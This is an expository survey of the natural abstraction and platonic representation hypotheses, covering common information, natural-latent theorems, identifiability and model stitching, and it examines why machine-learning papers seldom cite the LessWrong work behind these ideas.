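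Wyner (1975) looked for the simplest variable that makes X₁ and X₂ conditionally independent. *The Lossy Common Information of Correlated Sources* (2014) gives his definition of common information as the smallest possible value of I(X₁, X₂; U) over all variables U with this property, which is exact mediation. Suppose a sender describes X₁ to one receiver and X₂ to another, using one shared message and two private ones, and keeps the total length as short as possible. Wyner's common information is also the shortest the shared message can be.

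As *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) explains, the Gács–Körner quantity is never larger than the mutual information, and the mutual information is never larger than Wyner's. All three are equal only when the variable that both sides can compute also makes them independent. The LessWrong post *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* points out that this is precisely the condition for an exact natural latent. The earlier examples show both possibilities (all values are in bits):

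| Observables | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner | Exact natural latent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and complete caption | 2 | 2 | 2 | Yes, the event |
| Image and caption that never mentions the collar | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes, the animal |
| Image and caption that mentions the collar half the time | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | No |
| Weather on successive days | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 | No |

Wyner's solution for the weather is a hidden fair bit, and each day's weather is a copy of it with a 5.3% chance of error. Knowing either day's weather leaves about 0.30 bits of uncertainty about the hidden bit. This is a more even compromise than using today's weather as the latent, because today's weather would determine the latent completely and the other day's would leave 0.47 bits of uncertainty.

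The Gács–Körner quantity is extremely sensitive to noise. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are copies of one fair bit, but X₂ has a 1% chance of being replaced by an independent bit. In the post's calculation, the mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but the Gács–Körner quantity falls from 1 to 0 because every combination of values is now possible. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) shows that Wyner's quantity, by contrast, changes continuously with the probabilities. Slight noise is enough to destroy an exact natural latent, so Wentworth and Lorell's theorems depend heavily on their error bounds.

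A second post, *Approximate Natural Latents have Exact Prices*, calculates how small the errors can be. It measures redundancy by the weaker, stochastic definition, which asks how much X₂ would add to what X₁ already reveals about the latent, and vice versa. Let r₁ and r₂ be these two amounts. For any latent Λ:

r₁ + r₂ = I(Λ; X₁, X₂) − I(X₁; X₂) + mediation error

When the latent is today's weather, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.53 + 0 = 0.47 bits. In general, if one observer alone can't recover part of a latent, that part is either information beyond what the observables share or a sign that the latent doesn't explain everything they share.

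The post applies this to a die whose unknown bias Wentworth and Lorell expect to be an approximate natural latent. Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls. Adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her data and halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her ½ log₂ 2, or half a bit, of information about the bias, however long the runs are. For two almost identical measurements with normally distributed noise, the error is again close to half a bit for each observer if the latent must explain the whole correlation. Allowing some unexplained correlation can reduce the larger of the errors to about a fifth of a bit, but no further.

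An error of half a bit may not matter much in practice, because longer runs determine the bias more precisely, so the latent carries more and more information while the error stays about the same size. But the calculation counts against the idea that more data would eventually make the bias an exact natural latent.

Machine-learning researchers have also used common information directly. In *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues train a network to separate what two variables share from what is unique to each, using only samples of the data. Their definition of common information includes the Gács–Körner definition as a special case.

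### When predictions determine representations

Statisticians call a model identifiable if its observable behaviour determines its hidden parts. Dhimoila and colleagues express the platonic hypothesis in these terms. They assume that a shared latent space generates the data in every modality, and that each network reverses this process up to some transformation. Most of the difficulty is in specifying which transformations to allow.

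Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, answer this for a large family of models that includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and BERT. Each model represents an input x as a vector f(x) and has a vector g(y) for each possible output y. The probability of an output is:

P(y | x) = exp(⟨f(x), g(y)⟩) / Σ exp(⟨f(x), g(y′)⟩)

The sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Dividing the probability of one output a by that of another output b cancels the sum, so the logarithm of the ratio is ⟨f(x), g(a) − g(b)⟩. If two models make the same predictions, this number is the same in both, so each pair of outputs gives one equation relating their representations. If the outputs are varied enough to give as many independent equations as the representation has dimensions, one model's representation must be an invertible linear transformation of the other's.

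This theorem and Theorem 2 of Wentworth and Lorell both assume that two models make identical predictions, and both draw conclusions about the models' internal structure. Roeder and colleagues restrict the form of the model, which lets their conclusion cover its whole representation. Wentworth and Lorell allow any form, but their conclusion covers only latents that meet their two conditions.

A linear map also doesn't guarantee a high neighbour score, as *Identifiable Contrastive Learning with Automatic Feature Importance Discovery* (2023) points out. For example, the nearest neighbour of the point (0, 0) might be (1, 0), with (0, 2) further away. Multiplying every first coordinate by 3 moves (1, 0) to (3, 0), so (0, 2) is now closer.

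Real models agree only approximately in their predictions, and approximate agreement does not guarantee similar representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs two models that favour the same output for every input but arrange their output vectors in different orders. Lengthening those vectors makes both models more confident, so their predictions become arbitrarily close, while their representations stay fixed and no linear map connects them. Nielsen and colleagues also trained classifiers on small photographs and found that some performed about equally well despite having substantially different representations. They define a stricter distance between predictions that guarantees similar representations when it is small. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer by this distance,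 which fits Huh and colleagues' capacity hypothesis.

The natural-latent theorems also assume identical predictions about the observables. Nielsen and colleagues' result shows that extending such theorems to similar predictions requires a separate proof. It doesn't refute the theorems, since it concerns linear maps rather than entropies.

*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, 2026) takes that step for models of an environment. A transducer has hidden states, receives actions and produces outputs. Without further restrictions, two transducers can behave identically even though no approximate structure-preserving map connects their states. The result is stronger for two restricted kinds: linear transducers, whose states are vectors that change by linear maps, and predictive transducers, whose next state depends only on the current state, the action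 and the output. For these, under some conditions, the smallest transducers for similar behaviours all map approximately to a common one, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour. This supports convergence in real networks only if they contain linear or predictive transducers. Cifuentes cites experiments that partly found predictive ones, but knows of none that found linear ones.

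Research on data with several partial views comes closest to redundancy. In *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023), a network for each view can recover the latents that all the views share, but only as a block that may mix them together. Natural latents have the same limitation, since the theorems can't separate a gear's speed from its temperature.

In *An Empirically Grounded Identifiability Theory Will Accelerate Self-Supervised Learning Research*, Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) argue that identifiability can explain how platonic convergence arises when networks learn without labels. They concede that current theory can't explain why such training works as well as it does.

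### Is it only shared human data?

One essay on LessWrong makes the same objection to all three hypotheses. It accepts that networks converge, but attributes this to shared data, physical scale and training methods. Web crawls, Wikipedia and ImageNet are overlapping samples of what people put on the internet. Cameras record the wavelengths that people can see, and people point them at dogs and chairs, not at quarks or galaxies. Most networks are also biased toward simple, smooth functions. The essay suggests that a model trained only on quantum simulations might learn concepts with no human counterpart.

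The essay argues that even a model trained on everything, from photographs to protein structures, would not escape these limits, because all of its data would still come from human instruments. It also argues that concepts suited to different physical scales are unlikely to combine into one picture, because physicists' theories at those scales don't fit together smoothly.

*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) offers some evidence that a shared architecture makes networks alike even before training. Across language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, CKA similarity averaged 0.864 before training and 0.612 after. The paper concludes that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and shared data statistics. It also found that similarity was strongest on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed.

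Those numbers don't establish the conclusion. CKA can give high scores to unrelated representations in wide networks, and training might replace one kind of similarity with another instead of preserving part of the first. The paper also found almost no similarity in the models' first layer, because their vocabularies differ, and attributes the similarity in later layers to learned transformations. Architecture alone can't easily explain this pattern, but shared data could still explain all of these results.

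A mathematical result suggests that training methods matter too. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) studies a simplified type of network in which perfect agreement is possible, and shows that most of the lowest-error solutions don't produce it. So if trained networks of this type agree perfectly, the cause must be how training arrives at one of these solutions rather than another.

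*Representing Beauty* (2025) answers the shared-data objection by citing research in which networks and human brains arrange inputs in similar ways. Brains don't share an architecture or a training set with language models, so this counts against the narrowest version of the objection. It is weaker evidence against the broader version, because people took the photographs and wrote the text that networks learn from. Huh and colleagues suggest that brains and networks may be alike because they face similar tasks and data, and cite a study in which training data had a large effect on the resemblance.

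A commenter under the LessWrong essay reports unpublished experiments with a contrastive learner. Shuffling the order of its training data removed 95% of the signal, and the method also worked on gene expression, which has nothing to do with human writing. This suggests the method picks up real structure in both domains, but it doesn't show that two learners trained on different domains would share a representation.

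The objection doesn't affect the natural-latent theorems, which assume that agents agree about the observables, for whatever reason. It weakens the case for the broader claim about many kinds of mind, since current networks are a narrow sample. The mathematics behind the platonic hypothesis arguably supports the objection. The kernel depends on which events occur together in the data, so two learners whose data differ in this respect should learn different kernels. The objection matters least for universality, because a researcher who wants to reuse a circuit usually wants to use it in another network trained on similar data.

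### The convergent abstraction hypothesis

Another LessWrong post responds to a similar doubt with a rival proposal, the convergent abstraction hypothesis, which holds that learners form the same abstractions when they face similar pressures in similar environments. Sharks and dolphins, for example, evolved similar bodies because both needed to swim fast. The shared abstractions needn't be features of the world that every capable mind would find. Squid hunt in the same water as sharks and dolphins, but they lack a backbone and have a completely different body.

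The proposal predicts different amounts of convergence for different minds. Saving memory is useful to any learner, so aliens subject to the same physics should discover arithmetic and treat solid objects as units. If they are also roughly human-sized, they should have concepts like liquids, containers and tools. According to the post, they would share concepts such as money and promises only if they study people.

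Its main evidence is that image classifiers agree with people about which ordinary photographs show an apple, but a change that people can barely see can make a classifier label the apple a toaster. When researchers trained classifiers to give consistent answers at several image resolutions, the changes needed to fool them became much easier for people to understand. For example, the change that turned a cloud into a mountain added a dark outline and used the white of the cloud as snow. So a network may be able to learn a human-like concept of a mountain, but only with the right design. This is good evidence that agreement on ordinary inputs can hide differences, but weaker evidence against natural abstractions, since a defender could say that the first classifiers hadn't yet learned the natural concept.

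One commenter, unsure how the two hypotheses differ, noted that colours that cluster tightly when described by their red, green and blue components may not when described by hue, saturation and lightness. The commenter proposed that natural abstractions would require one description to be objectively right, whereas convergent abstractions require only that the learners use similar descriptions. Another commenter replied that information theory avoids this dependence on the choice of description, because a smooth distortion can destroy the visible clusters in a set of points without destroying the information about which group each point came from.

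The reply is correct about redescribing a single observable, since a reversible change to X₁ leaves every entropy in the theorems unchanged. It doesn't cover the choice of observables, which can change what information is redundant, as in Jenner and colleagues' two-particle example. To that extent, natural latents still depend on a description that the learners must share.

The post's author cares about the distinction mainly because of moral concepts. If "good" is a natural abstraction, a capable AI system trained on human data should learn a concept close to the human one. If it is only convergent, the two concepts could agree on familiar cases but diverge once the system optimises hard for its own version, as with the apple and the toaster. One commenter thought "good" was probably only convergent, because human moral instincts evolved in a primate that cooperates in large groups of non-relatives,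 and intelligent aliens descended from something like ants might not share them. Another replied that instincts and concepts are different, since people understand both egoism and altruism without being complete egoists or complete altruists. On that view, an AI system could learn the human concept of "good" without being motivated by it.

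## How each line of work began and whom it cites

Researchers were comparing separately trained networks several years before anyone wrote about natural abstractions or platonic representations. In 2015, Li and colleagues tried to match individual neurons across networks, and Lenc and Vedaldi tested whether one network could use another's representations. Bansal and colleagues extended that second test in 2021 and described the "Anna Karenina scenario".

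| Date | Event | Line of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Li and colleagues match neurons between networks | Universality |
| 2015 | Lenc and Vedaldi join the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another | Representational similarity |
| 2019 | Kornblith and colleagues compare networks' tables of similarities | Representational similarity |
| By early 2020 | Wentworth has begun his work on abstraction | Natural abstractions |
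| 2020 | Olah and colleagues propose that features and circuits are universal | Universality |
| Spring 2021 | Wentworth announces a project to test the natural abstraction hypothesis | Natural abstractions |
| 2021 | Bansal and colleagues describe the Anna Karenina scenario | Representational similarity |
| Autumn 2021 | Wentworth publishes the Telephone Theorem | Natural abstractions |
| Early 2023 | Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola start meeting | Platonic hypothesis |
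| March 2023 | Jenner and colleagues review Wentworth's work | Natural abstractions |
| 2023 | Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong from weak universality | Universality |
| 2024 | Huh and colleagues publish the platonic hypothesis | Platonic hypothesis |
| 2024 | Wentworth and Lorell write a first paper on natural latents | Natural abstractions |
| September 2025 | Wentworth and Lorell publish the theorems for two observables | Natural abstractions |
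| 2026 | Gröger and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues re-examine the platonic evidence | Platonic hypothesis |

The dates for Wentworth's early work are approximate because they come from Jenner and colleagues, who wrote in March 2023 that the work was over three years old, that he had announced the testing project almost two years earlier, and that the Telephone Theorem had been out for about a year and a half. The order of events doesn't show who influenced whom. What each group has said about its starting point and which earlier work it cites are better evidence of influence.

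### Different starting questions

Wentworth started by asking why anyone would use a high-level model when a low-level one is available. In an early post, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, he gives the example of typing "4+3" into a Python shell, a program that runs commands as one types them. A low-level description would cover the voltages and electric fields in small patches of silicon. But someone who wants to know what will appear on the monitor can ignore nearly all of this, because the exact voltages in the part of the chip that does the arithmetic affect anything more than a few microns away only through the high-level information they carry.

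Wentworth later gave a talk with the same title, and Topos Institute, a mathematical research organisation, hosts the slides. They cover billiard balls, electronics and then a pencil, and reach the natural abstraction hypothesis only at the end. One slide lists the singular values of a covariance matrix, which measure the strength of each pattern of covariation. The largest is about 598,000, the next is 121 and the third is 0.19, so nearly all the covariation lies along one direction. Wentworth then argues that small summaries of this kind must be common, because otherwise science could not work as it does in a world with so many variables.

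The AXRP interview of May 2022 places the hypothesis within a larger plan to understand agency. The topics include how *E. coli* find sugar and in what sense financial markets are agents. Neural networks are one more kind of system that might use natural abstractions, rather than the hypothesis's original subject.

Universality researchers, by contrast, began with trained networks and asked whether different networks had the same internal mechanisms. They could ask this without a theory of which summaries the physical world allows.

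### From meetings at MIT to the platonic paper

The platonic paper grew out of conversations that started in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, according to Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026). Larger networks trained on more data kept improving at many different tasks, and it was unclear why. Minyoung Huh, then a graduate student in Phillip Isola's laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began meeting regularly with Isola, Brian Cheung and Tongzhou Wang to discuss how scaling affects a network's internal representations.

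The article explains why the group compared models trained on different kinds of data. If two strong models trained on the same dataset end up alike, they may both have learned that dataset's quirks. Convergence between models trained on different datasets is better evidence that they have learned something about the world, and convergence between a vision model and a language model is better still.

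About a year after the first conversations, the four decided to write a paper. By then, other researchers had begun comparing vision models with language models. Huh ran his own comparison of five vision models with 11 language models, which became the paper's main evidence across modalities.

The Quanta Magazine article mentions neither natural abstractions nor the alignment forums. That is weak evidence by itself, since a magazine article has room for only a few influences and this one appeared three years after the meetings began. But the paper's citations are consistent with the same account, because most parts of its argument have precedents in academic machine learning or neuroscience, some of them in the authors' own work.

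The clearest case is the mathematical derivation, which concludes that the similarity of two representations should equal their pointwise mutual information (PMI). In 2014, Isola and three colleagues used PMI to find object boundaries in images. His 2015 doctoral thesis was on discovering perceptual structure from what occurs together in space and time. The central idea of the derivation was therefore in Isola's work about six years before Wentworth began writing about abstraction. Huh and colleagues cite both the 2014 paper and the thesis.

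Huh, Cheung and Isola co-wrote a 2023 paper on the bias of deep networks towards simple solutions, which the platonic paper cites for its simplicity bias hypothesis. The platonic paper's multitask scaling hypothesis restates what Cao and Yamins had called the contravariance principle. Its practice of comparing every pair of layers and keeping the highest score comes from Brain-Score, a project that compares networks with brains.

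### Model stitching

Much of the earlier evidence that Huh and colleagues review comes from a method called model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi used in 2015. The experimenter takes two trained networks, f and g, and keeps the first k layers of f and the later layers of g. A simple learned map, h, connects them:

input → f₁ … f_k → h → g_{k+1} … g_m → output

If the combined network performs well, the two representations at layer k are compatible, apart from the adjustment h makes. Lenc and Vedaldi found that a network trained on ImageNet could be stitched to one trained on photographs of places and still perform well, and that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. Bansal and colleagues showed that networks trained without labels align closely with networks trained on labelled images.

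In 2022, Moschella and colleagues connected models without learning a map between them. They used the similarities between inputs as a common format, so an encoder trained on one language, such as English, worked with a decoder trained on another, such as French. The same year, Merullo and colleagues found that a single linear map from a vision model to a language model was enough for the pair to caption images and answer questions about them.

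A successful stitch shows that one network can use another's representation to do a task, which similarity scores alone cannot show. By the end of 2022, stitching experiments had given academic researchers evidence of compatibility across datasets, languages and modalities. Someone who knew this literature could have arrived at the platonic hypothesis without reading anything on LessWrong.

### What two reference lists contain

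The comparison here uses the complete reference lists of the 2024 preprint by Huh and colleagues, in a version that carries the ICML proceedings notice, and of *Natural Latents*, in the version dated 5 September 2025. The first list was checked for Wentworth, for Olah and colleagues (2020), and for Li and colleagues (2015). The second was checked for Huh and colleagues and for Gács, Körner and Wyner, the information theorists who defined common information.

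Huh and colleagues cite about 140 works, but none of the three. They do cite the stitching papers, Kornblith and colleagues, Roeder and colleagues, the survey *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, and *Rosetta Neurons*, which Alexei Efros of the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote. Efros has advised three of the platonic paper's four authors, and he told Quanta Magazine that he thinks they are wrong. He argues that the Wikipedia images and captions in their main experiment contain very similar information by design, whereas much of what people encounter is hard to translate from one medium to another.

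The absence of Li and colleagues from the list is surprising, because they published an academic paper on whether separately trained networks learn the same representations. *Zoom In*, which appeared in a reviewed journal, is also missing. Publication on a forum could explain why Wentworth isn't cited, but it doesn't explain these two omissions.

Wentworth and Lorell list only five works:

- Quine's 1975 paper on theories that fit the same evidence, for the problem they want to solve
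- a 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues on sparse autoencoders, for interpretable structure inside networks
- a blog post on model merging, for the compatibility of different networks
- Huh and colleagues, also as evidence that networks converge
- Pearl's textbook on causality, for the diagrams in the proofs

The five references include nothing on common information, although the condition for an exact natural latent is the one under which the Gács–Körner and Wyner quantities coincide. They also include none of Wentworth's own forum posts, which he obviously knew about. An omission from such a short list is therefore little evidence of what its authors had read or thought relevant, and an omission from a list of 140 is only somewhat stronger evidence.

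The two papers also cite different philosophers on closely related problems. Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view that science is converging on the truth, and cite Newton-Smith, Putnam, and Hardin and Rosenberg, among others. Wentworth and Lorell ask when a scientific concept is guaranteed to survive a change of theory, as when general relativity reduces to Newtonian gravity. That question is familiar from convergent realism, but Wentworth and Lorell approach it through Quine.

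### The forum review that cites everyone else

In their review, Jenner and colleagues cite far more academic work than either paper does. On universality, they cite Li and colleagues, Olah and colleagues, and Chughtai and colleagues, and note that the evidence is mixed. For example, a 2019 study by McCoy, Min and Linzen found that separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently. The review also covers neuroscience, psychology and the philosophical debate over natural kinds, which are categories that reflect real structure in the world rather than human convention.

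This breadth partly reflects the background of Lawrence Chan, who wrote most of the section on related work and also co-wrote *A Toy Model of Universality* with two others. In at least this case, one person contributed to both universality research and the forum discussion of natural abstractions, which share a subject.

The review and the platonic paper both cite studies by Yamins and colleagues comparing artificial networks with the brain, and both discuss contrastive learning. In March 2023, Jenner and colleagues remarked that researchers in representation learning generally do not claim that the representations they study are universal. Around that time, Isola's group was starting the discussions that led to such a claim.

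The review also looked for mathematical relatives of Wentworth's ideas. One is the information bottleneck, a family of methods for compressing one variable while keeping what it reveals about another. Another is partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, give about a target, Y:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

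Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two fair coin flips, and Y records whether they match. Neither flip alone gives any information about Y, but the two together determine it, so the one bit of information they provide about Y is entirely synergistic. If X₁, X₂ and Y are instead all copies of one flip, the bit is entirely redundant.

Wentworth told the reviewers that he didn't find this approach useful for his purposes, because it deals with small systems and he was interested in the limit of large ones. He did not expect any definition of redundancy for small systems to have the properties he wanted. By 2025 his main theorems were about two observables, which weakened that reason. But the 2025 definition of redundancy has no target variable, and it is stricter because it requires each observable alone to determine the latent.

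Jenner and colleagues listed "Little engagement with existing work" among their criticisms of Wentworth's research, and singled out universality as the most notable example. Here is what the three works cite across the boundaries between the communities:

| Citing work | Wentworth's posts | Universality research | Platonic hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jenner and colleagues (2023) | Yes, as their subject | Yes, including Li, Olah and Chughtai and their colleagues | Not yet published |
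| Huh and colleagues (2024) | No | *Rosetta Neurons*, but neither Li nor Olah and colleagues | Their own proposal |
| Wentworth and Lorell (2025) | No | No, though they cite work on sparse autoencoders | Yes, as evidence |

Wentworth and Lorell's natural abstraction work cites the platonic work of Huh and colleagues, which does not cite natural abstraction work in return. But three works are far too few to estimate how often either community cites the other. The table omits the main universality papers and the 2025 and 2026 papers on the platonic hypothesis, some of which may cite natural abstractions. These lists also can't show whether other academic papers use the natural abstraction hypothesis. Finding those papers would require searching for works that cite Wentworth's posts.

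A citation may be missing because the authors never saw the work, judged it irrelevant or forgot it. Another version of the paper may also have a different reference list. Huh and colleagues, writing in 2024, could have cited the hypothesis itself, the earlier posts and the 2023 review, but not the natural-latent theorems of 2025.

Cifuentes, a newer theorist, asks whether transducers that behave alike must share internal structure. This is close to the question Wentworth and Lorell ask about Alice and Bob, but he introduces it with the platonic hypothesis and presents his theorems as support for that hypothesis.

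### Attempts to reach academics

Wentworth did present his ideas outside the forums, at a May 2021 summit held by the Topos Institute to connect applied category theory, its specialism, with AI safety. Category theory is a branch of mathematics concerned with structures and the maps between them. Topos Institute's *Finding the Right Abstractions* (2021) explains that category theorists had tools for building and layering abstractions, while many people in AI safety felt they needed better abstractions for thinking about intelligence, agency and optimisation.

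Hirsh, who wrote the report on the summit, says the event grew out of exchanges between Topos Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does mathematical research on AI safety. In *Cultivating Strategies*, Spivak (2021) told the participants that the Long-Term Future Fund had given $50,000 to bring them together. AI safety institutions therefore supported the first approach to these academics.

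The slides of Wentworth's talk refer readers to his LessWrong post introducing the project of testing the hypothesis, which links to the related posts. In a post announcing an abstraction talk, he said that the talk covered more material in one place than anything he had written and included some ideas that had not yet appeared in his posts. In 2021, a mathematician would have had no paper to cite for this work, only slides, a recording and a series of posts.

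Wentworth and Lorell wrote the first paper on natural latents about three years later, for the proceedings of ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of AI alignment. Their audience was already interested in alignment, so the paper was more a step towards academic publishing than an attempt to reach machine-learning researchers in general. In their post about the 2025 paper, they call the ILIAD version "mediocre". It used the weaker, stochastic definition of a natural latent, so every result came with an awkward qualification.

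They had known that the deterministic definition gave a cleaner argument, but worried that it might apply to too few real cases. They rewrote the paper when they thought they had proved their conjecture connecting the two definitions. That proof later failed. The theorems about deterministic latents didn't depend on it, but without it they no longer had their reason for thinking that they had lost no generality.

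The rewritten version appeared on arXiv, where machine-learning researchers post most of their preprints, and on LessWrong. It is in some ways easier for an academic to use than the earlier posts, because it has numbered theorems, full proofs and a worked example with code, and doesn't assume knowledge of those posts. However, it has only five references, so it gives specialists in information theory or identifiability little help in relating the results to their own field. The acknowledgements include the Long-Term Future Fund, which had also paid for the Topos summit, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

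The Shallow Review, a survey of AI safety research, estimates that the natural abstractions agenda has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. It names four people: Wentworth, Lorell, Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat.

The survey also lists the platonic paper among the agenda's outputs, along with *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, which has more than two dozen authors. Neither paper came from the four researchers the survey names, and the list seems to include work on the same subject regardless of who did it. Counting these papers as products of the agenda would greatly overstate its size and credit it with the platonic paper's hypothesis, even though that paper does not cite the agenda.

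## Why machine-learning papers do not cite the hypothesis

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" is the best test case. It argues for a claim close to Wentworth's, and it came out in May 2024, more than four years after he began writing about abstraction. Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola are not known to have explained the omission or mentioned his work at all. Quanta Magazine quotes Isola explaining that vision and language models become similar because "they're both shadows of the same world." Wentworth could have said much the same, but people with similar views often use similar words, so the resemblance doesn't show that Isola had read him. Any account of the four researchers' motives is therefore an inference from what they did and did not cite.

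Six explanations are plausible, and they predict somewhat different reference lists:

| Explanation | What we would expect if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| Forum posts are hard to find and cite | Huh and colleagues would cite the academic papers on the subject but little from the web |
| The two groups use different words | They would miss work in other vocabularies and find work in their own |
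| The agenda had no measure, dataset or experiment to build on | They would cite only work whose tools or results they used |
| The claims were informal and spread over many posts | A citation would become more likely once someone had collected and clarified the claims |
| Closer academic precursors were at hand | Each step of their argument would have an academic source, and some relevant academic papers would be missing too |
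| Authors avoid sources with low standing | They would leave out forum work that they knew and thought relevant |

### How much does one omission show?

Huh and colleagues also left out closely related academic work, so a prejudice against forums can't fully explain the missing citations. They cite *Rosetta Neurons* but not *Convergent Learning*, *Zoom In* or *A Toy Model of Universality*, which are also about universality.

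Suppose, then, that a relevant paper has a one in four chance of being cited even when nobody objects to where it appeared. Wentworth's posts would go uncited three times in four without any prejudice. Even if prejudice made the omission certain, the omission would be only 4/3 times as likely with it as without it. Someone who initially thought prejudice was as likely as not should raise that probability to about 57% after seeing the omission. Four hand-picked papers can't give a reliable rate, but the calculation shows how little we can learn from a single missing citation.

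### Finding and citing a forum post

Researchers usually find earlier work by searching academic databases such as Google Scholar or by following references from papers they already know. They also find new work when it cites theirs. LessWrong posts are free to read, but they are hard to find in any of these ways.

Citing a post takes only a web address, and Huh and colleagues were willing to cite material that had not gone through peer review. They cite a paper from OpenAI's blog, Meta's web announcement of a language model, a software library that one developer published on GitHub, and Jared Diamond's popular history *Guns, Germs and Steel*. However, most of their web sources describe models or software that they used, and they would have come across these without searching for related ideas.

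When the platonic paper came out, there was no academic paper on natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell posted theirs to arXiv 16 months later. If the lack of a paper was the main obstacle, theorists who study convergence should have started citing natural latents since then. But those citations might not lead anyone to the natural abstraction hypothesis, because the 2025 paper never uses the word "abstraction" and cites none of Wentworth's posts. A reader would have to find the hypothesis through the authors' LessWrong profiles, whose addresses are at the foot of the first page.

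### Different words for similar ideas

In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson showed that two literatures can be relevant to each other without their authors noticing. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous. Others reported that people with Raynaud's syndrome, whose fingers turn white and numb in the cold, tend to have more viscous blood. The two groups did not cite each other. Swanson connected their findings through blood viscosity and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

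The natural abstraction posts and the platonic paper also share an intermediate topic, mutual information. The Telephone Theorem concerns how much information distant parts of a system share, and the platonic derivation ends with a table of pointwise mutual information. But mutual information is so common in machine learning that a search for it would return a huge number of unrelated papers. The two literatures are also less separate than those in Swanson's example, because forum writers cite both. *An ontology of representations*, for example, names all three hypotheses in its introduction.

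"Abstraction" is an even worse search term, because machine-learning researchers use it in several other senses:

- In *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a simple algorithm abstracts a neural network if one can match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network without violating the network's causal laws.
- In *Abstraction Alignment* (2024), abstractions are the general categories in human knowledge. The paper draws them as a graph whose links run from specific concepts to general ones, such as from Montreal to Quebec, and asks whether a model has learned similar relationships.
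- In *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), which borrows the term from neuroscience, abstraction means that the vectors for a concept line up. For example, the step from "small" to "large" might point in the same direction for dogs as for cars.

Adding "alignment" to the search doesn't narrow it, because these papers also use the word, though not to mean making AI systems act in accordance with human values. In *Causal Abstraction*, an alignment is the matching between the algorithm and the network. The question in *Abstraction Alignment* is close to Wentworth's third claim, that natural abstractions are mostly the concepts people already use, but the resemblance is easy to miss because "alignment" has several unrelated meanings.

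Wentworth and Lorell also make their work harder to find by coining their own terms. They call a latent a "redund" if each observable determines it on its own. An information theorist would recognise this idea as the basis of Gács–Körner common information, but could not find their paper by searching for that term.

Differences in vocabulary don't explain the references in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" well. The paper cites convergent realism from the philosophy of science and the contravariance principle from writing on neuroscience, although both fields have their own vocabulary. It does not cite Li and colleagues' paper, which has "convergent" and "representations" in its full title. If vocabulary were the main obstacle, we would expect it to cite Li and colleagues and miss the other two.

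### Nothing to measure with

Much of the reference list in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" credits models, datasets and measures used in the paper. For example, the paper cites a 2017 study about finding a small piece of one image inside another, because its neighbour score is a variant of that study's measure. In 2024, Wentworth's posts contained no comparable model, dataset or measure to use.

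According to Jenner and colleagues, Wentworth originally developed the theory to test the natural abstraction hypothesis. He wanted a tool that would take a system and return its abstractions, which he could then compare across trained networks and with human concepts. Calculating the abstractions directly is infeasible. For example, working out what one part of a wooden chair tells us about another would require the joint probabilities of the states of many small patches of wood. With 100 patches and ten possible states per patch, the table of probabilities would have 10^100 entries.

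Wentworth first tried linear approximations, but they did not work. The Telephone Theorem was meant to narrow the search to quantities that are exactly equal in distant parts of the system. Finding such quantities means solving equations, which is hard but much easier than adding up probabilities over an astronomically large table. Jenner and colleagues thought the theorem was narrower than this description suggests.

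The reviewers also found it "worrying" that nobody had run a major experiment on a hypothesis that Wentworth considered mostly empirical. In April, September and December 2021, he had seemed optimistic about running experiments soon. In March 2023, almost two years after he announced the project, the reviewers thought that ordinary interpretability research was making more visible progress on the same question.

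Wentworth replied that he had run relatively simple checks the previous summer on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. He said he ran experiments only when they helped him find the right answers, not to impress other people. He also warned that experimenters often fail to measure what they think they are measuring, and he thought this was most likely with the details he had yet to work out. This is a reasonable way to decide what to do next, but it leaves other researchers with no result to cite.

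The lack of results partly explains why the citations go in only one direction. Wentworth and Lorell wanted evidence that networks converge, as did Huh and colleagues, but "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" had some and the forum posts had very little. A lack of experiments can't be the whole explanation, because Huh and colleagues cite Plato and Putnam for their ideas alone and do not cite Li and colleagues, who had both a method and measurements.

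### Informal claims in many posts

Before 2023, an outsider who wanted to cite the hypothesis would have had to choose among a long series of posts, many of which added a small piece to earlier ones. Jenner and colleagues warn that the informal style made it easy to confuse conjectures, proven claims and intuitions. One reader commented under their review that it was the first single post they could share that made people understand the work.

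The review's main criticism of the method was its lack of precision. Jenner and colleagues thought examples and intuition were an excellent way to introduce an idea, but wanted exact statements soon afterwards, for three reasons. Writing out a proof exposes mistakes, such as the one Wentworth told them about in his own work. Precision also makes criticism easier, since one counterexample refutes an exact claim, whereas the critic of a vague claim has to refute every reading of it. And it helps readers distinguish what has been proved from what is speculation.

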